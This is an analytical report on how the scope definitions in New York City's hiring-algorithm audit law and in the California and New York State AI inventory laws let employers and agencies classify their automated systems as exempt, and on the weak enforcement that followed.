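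DCWP said the deletion was meant to make the definition more "focused". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, replied that employers could avoid coverage by calling a tool's outputs "recommendations" that staff then approve automatically. If staff considered nothing else, the first part of the test would still apply, but DCWP would need evidence of what they had considered.

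### The separate definition of machine learning

A tool must also use one of the techniques the law lists, and DCWP gave the whole list a single definition. The September and December drafts of that definition set three conditions. The technique had to generate a prediction or classification, such as an applicant's likelihood of success. A computer had to at least partly identify the inputs, their relative importance, and other parameters, to make the result more accurate. The inputs and parameters also had to be refined "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data". Cross-validation means repeatedly checking a model on parts of the data held back from its training.

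HireVue, which sells video interviewing and assessment software, objected to the last condition at the January hearing. Its chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, pointed out that cross-validation is good practice but optional, so a vendor that skipped it might avoid the law. The draft accepted training and testing data as an alternative to cross-validation, so it would still have covered many of those vendors. But the condition rewarded the wrong developers, because those who released a model without testing it had the best claim to be exempt.

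DCWP removed the condition from the final rule and said it had changed the definition "to expand its scope". It also clarified that a technique need not have "other parameters" to qualify. The final rule therefore covered more technology than the drafts, but its three-part test remained as narrow as in December.

The final rule kept the condition that a computer identify the inputs and their importance. Data & Society had asked DCWP to delete it, or at least to replace an "and" with an "or", because people usually choose the inputs of a résumé tool before any machine learning begins. The condition also seems to exclude formulas whose weights people set by hand. An employer could deduct ten points for every career gap, which might well disadvantage women who had stayed home with children, and the formula would not count as machine learning. Credo AI's example was a program that scores applicants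 by matching résumé keywords to the job description. The final rule probably still excludes it if people choose the keywords and the program has learned nothing from data.

Because the hiring law's definition includes the words "at least in part," it can cover simple statistical models in which people choose the inputs and a computer estimates how much each should count. Groves and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the definition limits the law to deep learning, the use of large neural networks that find their own patterns in data.

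### The arguments over breadth

Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments that DCWP received in January 2023. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Labour unions and other workers' groups were poorly represented. In general, vendors and platforms considered the law too broad and burdensome, while civil society groups considered it too narrow. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it. Some of the researchers had themselves taken part on the civil society side.

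Several of the letter writers could accept the Council's phrase "substantially assist", which DCWP could not have repealed by rule in any case, but they objected to DCWP's explanation of it. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted DCWP to give the phrase its ordinary meaning, or to cover any output that was "an important or significant factor". BABL AI, which audits algorithms, argued that employers buy these tools precisely because they expect substantial help from them. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, asked DCWP to delete the comparison of weights and restore "or modify".

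Employers had good reasons to want a clear test. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. A company cannot easily tell from the word "substantially" whether it needs an audit. The payroll company ADP welcomed DCWP's first draft because it confined the law to tools that were the primary factor in a decision and excluded "supplemental uses" of machine learning. ADP also opposed making every employer commission its own audit of a shared tool, saying this would burden small and medium-sized businesses.

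The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, asked DCWP for a much narrower rule that would keep only the part about sole reliance and exempt automated searches of résumés for skills or experience. It argued that companies needed these tools to consider large numbers of applicants during a labour shortage, and that AI helped them avoid their own unconscious bias. The claim about bias is a weak reason to avoid an audit, since an audit can help test it.

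The definition also risked covering ordinary software. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the consultant Brad Schneider warned that the law might include "virtually any test" and suggested limiting it to assessments based on AI and machine learning. HireVue described a chatbot that asks applicants whether they are over 18 and uses machine learning to understand that "yep" means yes. Auditing that chatbot for racial bias would probably achieve little. DCWP dealt with a similar problem by excluding programs that only transcribe an interview or convert a résumé to another file format.

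These arguments support a clear boundary, but they don't show that it should depend on how much weight a score carries. Data & Society proposed auditing every algorithmic system that scores applicants, whatever the score's weight. Employers could apply that test without measuring anyone's judgement, and DCWP could check it by looking at the software. The test would cover more minor tools, so DCWP would need further exemptions for cases like HireVue's chatbot. Comparing weights also didn't give everyone the promised clarity. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was "too open for interpretation" about which systems it covered.

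Some businesses had commercial reasons to want a broad law. Audit firms stood to gain customers from one. Frida Polli, the founder of the hiring software company Pymetrics, wanted both old and new tools audited so that they would compete on equal terms. Schneider's proposal would have left older kinds of test unaudited. In a statement read at the January hearing, Polli said DCWP's draft would exempt many and perhaps most hiring technologies.

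Selvena Brooks-Powers, a Council member who had voted for the law, told the same hearing that the draft gave employers a loophole because people always have some role in hiring. Her testimony is better evidence of what one supporter wanted than of what the whole Council meant by "substantially", a word it chose over the twelve organisations' broader "aid".

### What the record shows about lobbying

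The comments prove that businesses asked for a narrower definition. They also record several requests that DCWP refused:

| Request or warning in January 2023 | Made by | Result in the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the sole-reliance part of the test | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Refused |
| Let employees of the same company carry out audits | ADP | Refused |
| Restore "or modify" | Sanford Heisler Sharp | Refused |
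| Stop requiring a computer to identify the inputs | Data & Society | Refused |
| Close the gap created by cross-validation | HireVue | Accepted |

DCWP's three-part test fell between the Chamber's position and the critics', but it left many common uses uncovered. The test was already in the September proposal, before the public could comment on it, so any lobbying that produced it must have happened earlier. DCWP deleted "or modify" after the first round of comments. It attributed the changes in that draft to issues the comments had raised, but did not identify who had asked for this deletion. ADP had praised the September wording, which still included "modify".

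The claim that lobbying caused the narrowing comes mainly from people who took part in the debate or worked under the law. A coalition of New York civil rights and community groups wrote to Mayor Eric Adams in January 2023 that "pro-business interests" had encouraged regulators to adopt an extremely narrow definition. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed knew how the law had been drafted and described efforts by AI vendors and large employers to weaken the definition. The interviewees are anonymous, and the paper does not trace specific wording to meetings or drafts.

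Groves and colleagues nevertheless conclude that industry lobbying led to a definition so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. Employers have published few audits, which is consistent with this conclusion but cannot show why DCWP chose its wording. Internal drafts and records of DCWP's meetings before September 2022 would be better evidence of its reasons.

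## What happened when employers decided for themselves whether they were covered?

Very few employers published an audit, and outsiders usually cannot tell why the others did not. DCWP was better placed to find out, but for the first two years it mostly waited for complaints, and the city's helpline misdirected most of the state auditors' test calls.

### Searching as a job applicant would

*Null Compliance* started with a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added 100 leading internship providers and some employers from a pilot study, and removed businesses far from New York. It then drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched these employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated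 job seeker might. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices from these employers. The other 124 accounted for the remaining four reports and one notice. Only 11 employers had published both documents. Some of those that published only one may have met only half of their obligations, though an employer can also send the notice by email or post.

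The sample over-represents employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The search also missed some audit reports, which two employers supplied when the research team wrote to the employers to check its results.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

These counts cannot be turned into a compliance rate because nobody publishes a list of the employers that use a covered tool. An employer with no published audit may be complying with the law or breaking it, a problem known as null compliance.

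*Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why a search might find nothing. These reasons have different legal consequences, shown in the right-hand column and inferred from the law's requirements.

| Why a search finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
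| It accepts that its tool is covered but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes |
| It has an audit and sends notices to applicants directly | Not by sending the notices that way |
| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

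Twenty-six employers completed a short survey from the research team, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the study's most direct evidence of how employers classified themselves, but it is thin. More than 350 employers did not complete the survey, and "does not apply" could mean that a company had no such software, had no jobs in New York, or gave its software's scores too little weight for the law to cover it.

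One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. For New York applicants, this is not avoidance, because the tool no longer scores them. Applicants in other cities are still scored by it without the audit that New York requires.

Some employers seem to have misread the test. They told job seekers that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, as if that exempted them, but the law also covers a tool whose score outweighs every other criterion. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. A published audit is therefore not firm proof that the law applied, and a missing one is not proof of a violation.

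Outsiders may be unable to check even an honest employer's answer. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, notes in its summary, *New Research*, that a hiring manager may pay most attention to the AI's output whatever its official weight, and that it is unclear how anyone would find out.

### The reasons companies gave their lawyers and auditors

In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding audits from only five companies, and asked lawyers and auditors about the rest. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said that several clients had put their audits aside after DCWP issued its final rule in April. They had concluded that people were involved enough in their decisions for the tool to fall outside the law. Because these companies had been planning audits until they saw the final definition, this is good evidence that the scope clause reduced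 the number of audits, though it is one auditor's account of an unspecified number of clients.

Some of those companies may have been wrong about the law. Suppose a tool ranks 500 résumés and recruiters read only the top 30. People make every later decision about those 30, but the score alone eliminated the other 470. K.C. Halm, a lawyer, told Fleischer-Black that this arguably counts as relying solely on the tool, and DCWP's own example of résumé screening supports that reading. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, acknowledged that recruiters often do not review all the lowest-ranked applications. Employers can reply that recruiters look beyond the top scores when the tool returns too few good candidates. The strength of that reply depends on how often recruiters do this, which outsiders cannot observe.

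Simple screening questions raise a similar difficulty. An employer may ask whether applicants hold a certificate, live in the right place or can lift a certain weight, and reject those who answer no. One such question looks like an ordinary job requirement, but a long series of them, combined by sophisticated software, might become the main factor in the decision. Lawyers could not say at what point that would happen.

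Companies had also discussed two ways to avoid posting an audit publicly, however much weight they gave the score. One was to stop using the tools for New York jobs, as the employer in the student survey did. The other was to show the audit only to candidates, on the theory that this counted as publishing it. That theory is hard to reconcile with DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, which states that information about the audit must be "publicly available".

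The 16 auditors and other experts interviewed for *Auditing Work* between July and December 2023 gave similar accounts. One said the definition created "huge loopholes". Another said the first hurdle was often a client asking whether the audit was a good use of resources. These interviews cannot establish the study's claim that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors mainly meet companies already considering an audit, so they have little direct knowledge of employers that never contacted one.

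Some auditors described employers that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These employers had not placed themselves outside the law, so a narrow definition cannot explain why they withheld the audit, though the numbers in it might.

### The number an employer might not want to publish

The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours members of one group with how often it favours the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

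- The selection rate for men is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5.
- The selection rate for women is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4.
- The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

In this example the women's ratio is exactly 0.8, the threshold that American employers watch. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. With one fewer successful woman, the ratio would be 0.78. This is only a rule of thumb. A low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that the method measures something the job requires. An employer could also lose a lawsuit despite a high ratio.

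Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, but any applicant's lawyer can then see the figure, as can the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. An employer that withholds the audit risks daily fines that could total $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. *Null Compliance* argues that a discrimination case can cost much more, but in the case it cites, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled with the EEOC for $365,000, less than a year of those fines. The argument is stronger after accounting for the chance of being caught, because a company that does not expect DCWP to investigate has little reason to fear a large maximum fine.

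Some evidence suggests that employers held back bad results. The student survey found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors told interviewers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail that rule. One employer had also taken down a report that showed low ratios in two categories. It did not answer the researchers' questions and may have stopped using the tool.

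Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection makes the pattern less clear. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some software vendors. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. Both findings can be right, because the reports in the student survey contained about 30 ratios each, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent. But the higher figure shows that many organisations published unfavourable numbers, so fear of lawsuits cannot have kept everyone with such numbers from publishing them.

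Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software. The difference doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because some tracking software only stores and sorts applications, some of the companies may not hire in New York, and some may give the software's scores little weight.

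### How missing data can hide a low ratio

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 percent lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they included.

Suppose that another 20 people applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that all 20 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 women out of 120, for a selection rate of 0.33 and an impact ratio of 0.67, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule. If it advanced them all, it advanced 60 out of 120, for a rate of 0.5 and a ratio of 1, which is perfect equality. The published ratio would be 0.8 in either case, or in any case in between.

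If *x* applicants are missing from the data, and a group has *n* known applicants of whom *s* advanced, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most successful group gives the range for the impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

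That test is deliberately extreme because it assumes, for each group in turn, that every missing applicant belonged to it. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28 percent. Even that is only the share of ratios that could have been too low if the unknown applicants fared badly, so it does not show how many actually were.

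Ratios can also be unreliable when groups are small. One of the five early audits, by the insurer The Hartford, covered two jobs with 140 and 136 applications, and some groups had fewer than ten applicants. In a group of eight, one more success raises the selection rate by 12.5 percentage points. Several of The Hartford's small groups had ratios between 0.33 and 0.79, and the audit includes a warning that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless". Morgan Stanley's audit covered 263,064 applications and had no ratio below 0.9. DCWP lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids some meaningless ratios but often leaves out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

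The audits also fit poorly with the law's scope clause. Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how that employer uses a score, but the audit can pool data from many employers and may include little or no data from that one. The audit's median cutoff can also be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the published audit shows a ratio of 0.92 for women. If the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and eight of them are men, the women's ratio at that stage is 0.25, which the audit would not show.

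### State auditors examine the regulator

In December 2025, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's office published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm DLA Piper.

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law. DCWP did not use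 its formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

The contrast between one and 17 shows that DCWP's reviews were poor, but it does not measure how many employers wrongly decided that the law did not cover them. DCWP took the 32 companies from lists that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. All 32 had published something, so DCWP did not check any employers that had published nothing.

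DCWP relied on complaints to find the others. When state auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help only to a limited extent, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them and have almost no way to learn how much the score counted. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

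In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, and more use of the technology office's expertise. It also agreed to monitor whether companies renewed their audits each year, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

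Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the state auditors had found. It kept the option of looking at selected cases. Limited resources are a reasonable justification, since the department has many other laws to enforce and this one potentially covers thousands of employers. But DCWP had made little effort to collect evidence of violations, so it could not infer much from the lack of it.

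The state auditors concluded that the law allows DCWP to enforce it proactively, and that DCWP rarely did so. *Null Compliance*, however, says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The auditors' reading is more convincing, partly because DCWP defended its approach by citing a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority.

### Enforcement in 2026

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller's audit described such actions as rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to make sure that employers had fixed the problems. There may therefore have been a few that the researchers had not heard about.

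DCWP has since taken a tougher general approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. A new research and analytics division will help with complex investigations that depend on data. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws.

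This gives employers more reason to revisit decisions they made in 2023. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools, pricing models and customer service chatbots. But its examples of DCWP's priorities, such as hard-to-cancel subscriptions, come largely from consumer protection. The rule proposals it highlights deal with hidden fees and chatbots and would not change who needs a hiring audit.

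### Weighing the explanations

Some employers must have published nothing because the law didn't cover them, since DCWP's rule leaves out many common uses of hiring software. The studies cannot show how many, because none had access to the software and hiring procedures of employers that published nothing.

White's account of clients who put their audits aside is evidence of self-classification, which can be correct or mistaken, but it does not establish avoidance. His clients seem to have changed their view of the law, and nothing in his account suggests that they changed how they hired. To prove avoidance, an investigator would need records of a company's hiring process from before and after it took legal advice.

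The auditors' accounts of clients who paid for audits and then withheld them are the most direct evidence that employers feared liability. These accounts are anonymous and give no numbers, so they show that this happened but not how often. The shortage of low ratios in the student survey also suggests fear of liability, but employers with good results may simply have been more willing to commission an audit.

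Ignorance of the law is a poor explanation for the largest companies, which have legal departments and had seen two years of public argument over it. It may matter more for small businesses. DCWP held three public information sessions in May 2023, for employers, for rights advocates and for auditors, but the state auditors thought its outreach was minimal. No study measured how many employers knew about the law. A survey would need careful design, because asking employers about their compliance also tells them that the law exists.

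Weak enforcement explains the later evidence better than the earlier evidence. Audits were already scarce in the first weeks, when employers could only guess how DCWP would enforce the law. By 2024 they had seen more of how it acted. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool that remains in use. Some employers may have stopped publishing after seeing others do so without consequence. Others may have stopped using the tool, or posted a new report that the researchers did not find.

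These explanations can also apply together to the same employer. Suppose a company's private audit gives a ratio of 0.7. The company is reluctant to publish the result because it fears a lawsuit, its lawyers find a plausible argument that the score does not outweigh the interview, and it does not expect DCWP to check. It might have published if any one of these three reasons were absent, so its silence cannot be attributed to a single cause.

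DCWP could take a random sample of employers that have published nothing, ask which tools they use and whether they hold unpublished audits, and watch their recruiters at work. That would distinguish employers that have no tool from those that correctly decided their tool wasn't covered, those that decided this wrongly, and those that are hiding audit results. The interviews and demonstrations DCWP has promised would suit this work. But because it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, it may seldom use them on the employers about which the least is known.

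## How have public agencies left systems off their own lists?

Mostly, agencies decided for themselves that a system did not meet the legal definition, and nobody checked the agencies that reported nothing. California's agencies reported no high-risk systems in the state's first inventory and six in use in the second, although the definition had not changed. New York State's motor vehicle department kept facial recognition out of its own AI controls by using a narrower definition than the state's.

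### California's empty inventory

California's AB 302, signed in October 2023, requires the state's Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that agencies use, buy, develop or propose. To be listed, a system must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, that helps make discretionary decisions and materially affects people. Those decisions must also have "a legal or similarly significant effect", for example on access to housing, education, employment, credit or health care, or in criminal justice.

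This definition is fairly broad. It uses the word "assist" without the qualifier "substantially" found in New York City's hiring law, and it explicitly mentions scores. Yet when the California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies, none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

The news organisation CalMatters (2025) quickly found two agencies whose answers looked wrong. The corrections department was giving most inmates recidivism scores, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and had used one of its scoring tools, COMPAS, for at least a decade. The Employment Development Department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud. Over the holidays at the end of 2020, it paused benefits for 1.1 million people, and about 600,000 of their claims later proved legitimate.

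The evidence against the corrections department is stronger, because the employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software. It said its fraud detection had to stay confidential to avoid helping criminals. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said each agency was responsible for interpreting the law. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said, adding that even from a contract, his department could not tell whether an agency was using a system.

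Agencies got little help with that interpretation. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises anyone who needs help interpreting the law to contact their legal counsel. It does give worked examples of high-risk systems, including an AI system that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits but leaves the decision to staff. That is fairly similar to a fraud score that leads staff to question a claim.

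In 2025 Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research surveillance and privacy, requested the data behind the inventory. In CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), they describe receiving a single spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" that listed "no" for each agency. They found no sign that the department had asked anything further.

The count of zero was also hard to reconcile with the state's own cost estimates. In 2024, legislative staff analysed a bill that would have required risk assessments for a similar class of algorithms and estimated that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. That would explain only part of the discrepancy, because AB 302 also covers systems that agencies have only proposed.

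### The same definition, a year later

The second inventory came out in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) covers 175 survey responses and lists six systems in use:

- The corrections department uses COMPAS, a second risk score called the California Static Risk Assessment, and a tool that recommends responses to parole violations and whether to discharge people from parole.
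- California State University uses Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in online exams, and Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays.
- The Employment Development Department uses the Thomson Reuters fraud software.

The entry for the Static Risk Assessment describes software that uses age, gender and criminal history to predict whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release, and gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 bars a person from the state's community re-entry programmes and places them under "High Control" supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a person who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. On a natural reading of AB 302, this software assists a decision in criminal justice.

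The employment department's entry also weakens its earlier case for secrecy. In the entry, the department names the vendor and says that the software sorts claims into high, medium and low risk. It also discloses that the software uses criminal records and the location of mobile devices. A fraudster could learn something from these details, but the department evidently decided it could publish them.

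According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the technology department attributed the longer list to a more thorough evaluation, which included meeting agencies and questioning them about their systems. But the department said it held these meetings with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Agencies could also add a system after the deadline, but the inventory describes no interviews with those that reported none. The meetings therefore cannot fully explain why the corrections and employment departments changed their answers. Press coverage that had named both departments may also have contributed.

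It is reasonable to let agencies make the first decision, since they know how their staff use a program and a central office surveying 182 agencies does not. But questioning only the agencies that answer yes can make the list shorter and more accurate without finding any system that an agency wrongly left out.

### Seven withdrawals

The interviews led six agencies to withdraw seven systems they had first reported as high-risk, and the technology department agreed with every withdrawal.

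| System | Agency | Main reason for withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Mobility Insights | Transportation | Informs broad research, not decisions about individuals |
| Vulnerable Roadside Users | Transportation | Same |
| SentinelOne | Institute for Regenerative Medicine | A cybersecurity tool that materially affects no natural person |
| ACC7 Avigilon | Science Center | Automated features are switched off |
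| Legislative Bill Analysis | Finance | Materially affects no natural person |
| Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling | Rehabilitation | Uses only "compilations of data", which the law excludes |
| Funding Portal | Health Care Access and Information | Uses none of the listed techniques to determine eligibility |

Most of these reasons are plausible. An inventory of high-risk systems doesn't need to include antivirus-style software, and a tool with its automated features switched off makes no decisions. The bill analysis tool is a harder case. Siegel Singh (2026), of the Federation of American Scientists, describes it in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* as a way to assess what proposed laws would cost the state. Such estimates could influence budgets that affect millions of people, but the tool makes no judgement about any individual, and the finance department took that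 to mean the tool had no material effect.

The agencies justified the last two withdrawals by the kind of computation the software performs. The health agency's reason would not show that its portal was harmless, because an eligibility formula that uses no statistics or AI can still wrongly refuse someone money, as Idaho's Excel formula did. The rehabilitation department's reason seems inconsistent with its system's name, which includes "Analytics and Modeling", but the name alone does not prove that the system does more than compile data.

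Two small changes in wording also made the test narrower than the statute's. The transportation department wrote that Traffic Mobility Insights did not "substantially assist" human decisions, but AB 302 requires only that a system assist them. The technology department asked agencies whether an output was used for "immediate decision making" or as part of a more comprehensive review, a distinction the law does not make. Applied strictly, that distinction would have removed COMPAS from the list, because the corrections department trains its staff never to rely on the score alone. COMPAS stayed on the list, so the question was apparently not decisive, but an agency that wanted to report nothing could use it as a reason.

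Copeland and Glaberson name two other systems that are still missing. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other is a model that predicts the "risk" of people enrolled in Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme. If their descriptions are correct, both systems seem to fall within the law's health care category.

Some bodies are missing because the law's definition of a "state agency" leaves out the Legislature, the courts, the University of California and most boards. CalMatters reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos. AB 302 does not require anyone to list it. The State Compensation Insurance Fund did not complete the survey. It cited a different section of the code, under which the whole chapter "shall not apply" to it, and the technology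 department granted an exception.

### New York State's definition and an agency's own

New York State began with a policy rather than a statute. Its Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, with computer vision as an example. The definition excludes "basic calculations" and "basic automation". The policy applies only to systems that could "directly impact the public", and a footnote lets each agency "reasonably" determine which ones do, in consultation with the technology office.

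State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli audited how four agencies had applied this policy and published the results in April 2025. One of his main criticisms, Bay News 9 (2025) reported, was that agencies could decide for themselves which uses of AI were responsible. The policy did not let them decide what counted as AI, but at least one agency did so anyway.

The Department of Motor Vehicles has used facial recognition for well over a decade to catch people applying for licences under false identities. Tina Kim, a deputy comptroller, explained in an interview for WRGB's *Comptroller* that the department had written its own AI procedures, which defined AI in a way that left out facial recognition. The department therefore did not apply its AI controls to the system. Kim thought the department had the best AI programme of the four agencies.

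The department replied that its facial recognition was not AI. The comptroller's office disagreed, and the policy supports the comptroller because matching a face to a photograph is a standard computer vision task. An agency could adopt its own policy only if it included all the state's requirements, so a narrower definition could not exempt the department from them.

Another audited agency, the Office for the Aging, gives lonely older people an AI companion to talk to. It said it had not known about the policy and that the policy did not apply to its use of AI, but it agreed to act on the recommendations. The auditors could not tell whether the systems the Department of Transportation was piloting were AI, and advised the department to ask the technology office.

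### The first state inventory

By then New York had passed a law requiring a public inventory. It took effect in July 2025. The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* keeps most of the policy's definition but tightens the important phrase. A system now "directly" affects the public if it would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights. The law's examples include law enforcement, hiring and eligibility for benefits.

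New York State published its AI inventory on December 30, 2025. It listed 19 systems from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, compared the list with contracts and earlier publicity. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed two tools, one for verifying documents and one for translating forms, but not facial recognition. Eight months earlier, the comptroller had objected to leaving facial recognition out of the department's AI controls.

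The state's homeland security division and the State Police both used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The division listed it, but the State Police did not appear in the inventory at all. A spokesperson told Zou that the police used Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations". That could be an argument that it does not meaningfully influence anything, but neither the police nor the technology office would clarify whether the police had submitted any systems.

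Dataminr may be missing from the inventory because the police decided it was out of scope or failed to report it. The police may also have reported it and the technology office withheld it, since the law allows the office to leave out information that would endanger the security of its systems or that the state's public records law protects. Dru Rai, who directs the office, told legislators in February that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" and guessed that withholding was the reason. The office has not published the number of systems withheld. According to a note with the inventory, the office has not independently validated the entries.

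The Division of Criminal Justice Services, which oversees criminal intelligence centres across the state, told Zou that the technology office itself had found that none of the division's products met the definition of AI. The division pays for local police technology such as AI-powered licence plate readers, but it does not track how grant recipients use AI. Local police may use those readers without any state agency having an AI system of its own to report.

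State spokespeople say the office has since given agencies more training and documentation. In June 2026 the office revised the policy so that the reporting duty applies to "state agencies" instead of "state entities". Zou could not determine whether the narrower term still covers bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority.

### Lists of surveillance technology

Cities that regulate police surveillance have had a related problem, because their laws usually start from the technology that collects information about people. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examines Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and similar efforts in five other cities for lessons about overseeing algorithms, partly because many surveillance technologies have algorithmic components.

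A review of a device may not cover those components. A city could approve a licence plate reader after examining where the cameras will stand and how long police will keep the images, without asking how often the software misreads a plate. The vendor could later add a feature that searches for unusual travel patterns, while the camera would look the same and already be on the list.

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act relies on the police department's own descriptions of its tools. According to Copeland and Glaberson, the department's inspector general and outside groups have shown that the police used loopholes to avoid scrutiny of technologies such as robot dogs and described their capabilities vaguely. Copeland and Glaberson do not include the department's response.

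They go further and argue that transparency laws normalise automated systems by building an expensive bureaucracy around them instead of asking whether the government should use them at all. A list cannot settle that question. But prisoners' lawyers can learn from California's second inventory that a score of 5 excludes a prisoner from a programme, which helps anyone who wants to challenge the rule.

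### Do broader definitions produce fuller lists?

New York State's definition is broader than California's in one respect, because it doesn't require a decision to have a legal or similarly significant effect. The state listed 19 systems, compared with California's six in use. But some of the additional entries are minor, such as Google Translate for forms, and the facial recognition system is missing. New York City reported 86 tools for 2025, even though its definition covers only certain techniques and effects. The definitions alone can't explain that difference, and the city's agencies had more practice at reporting.

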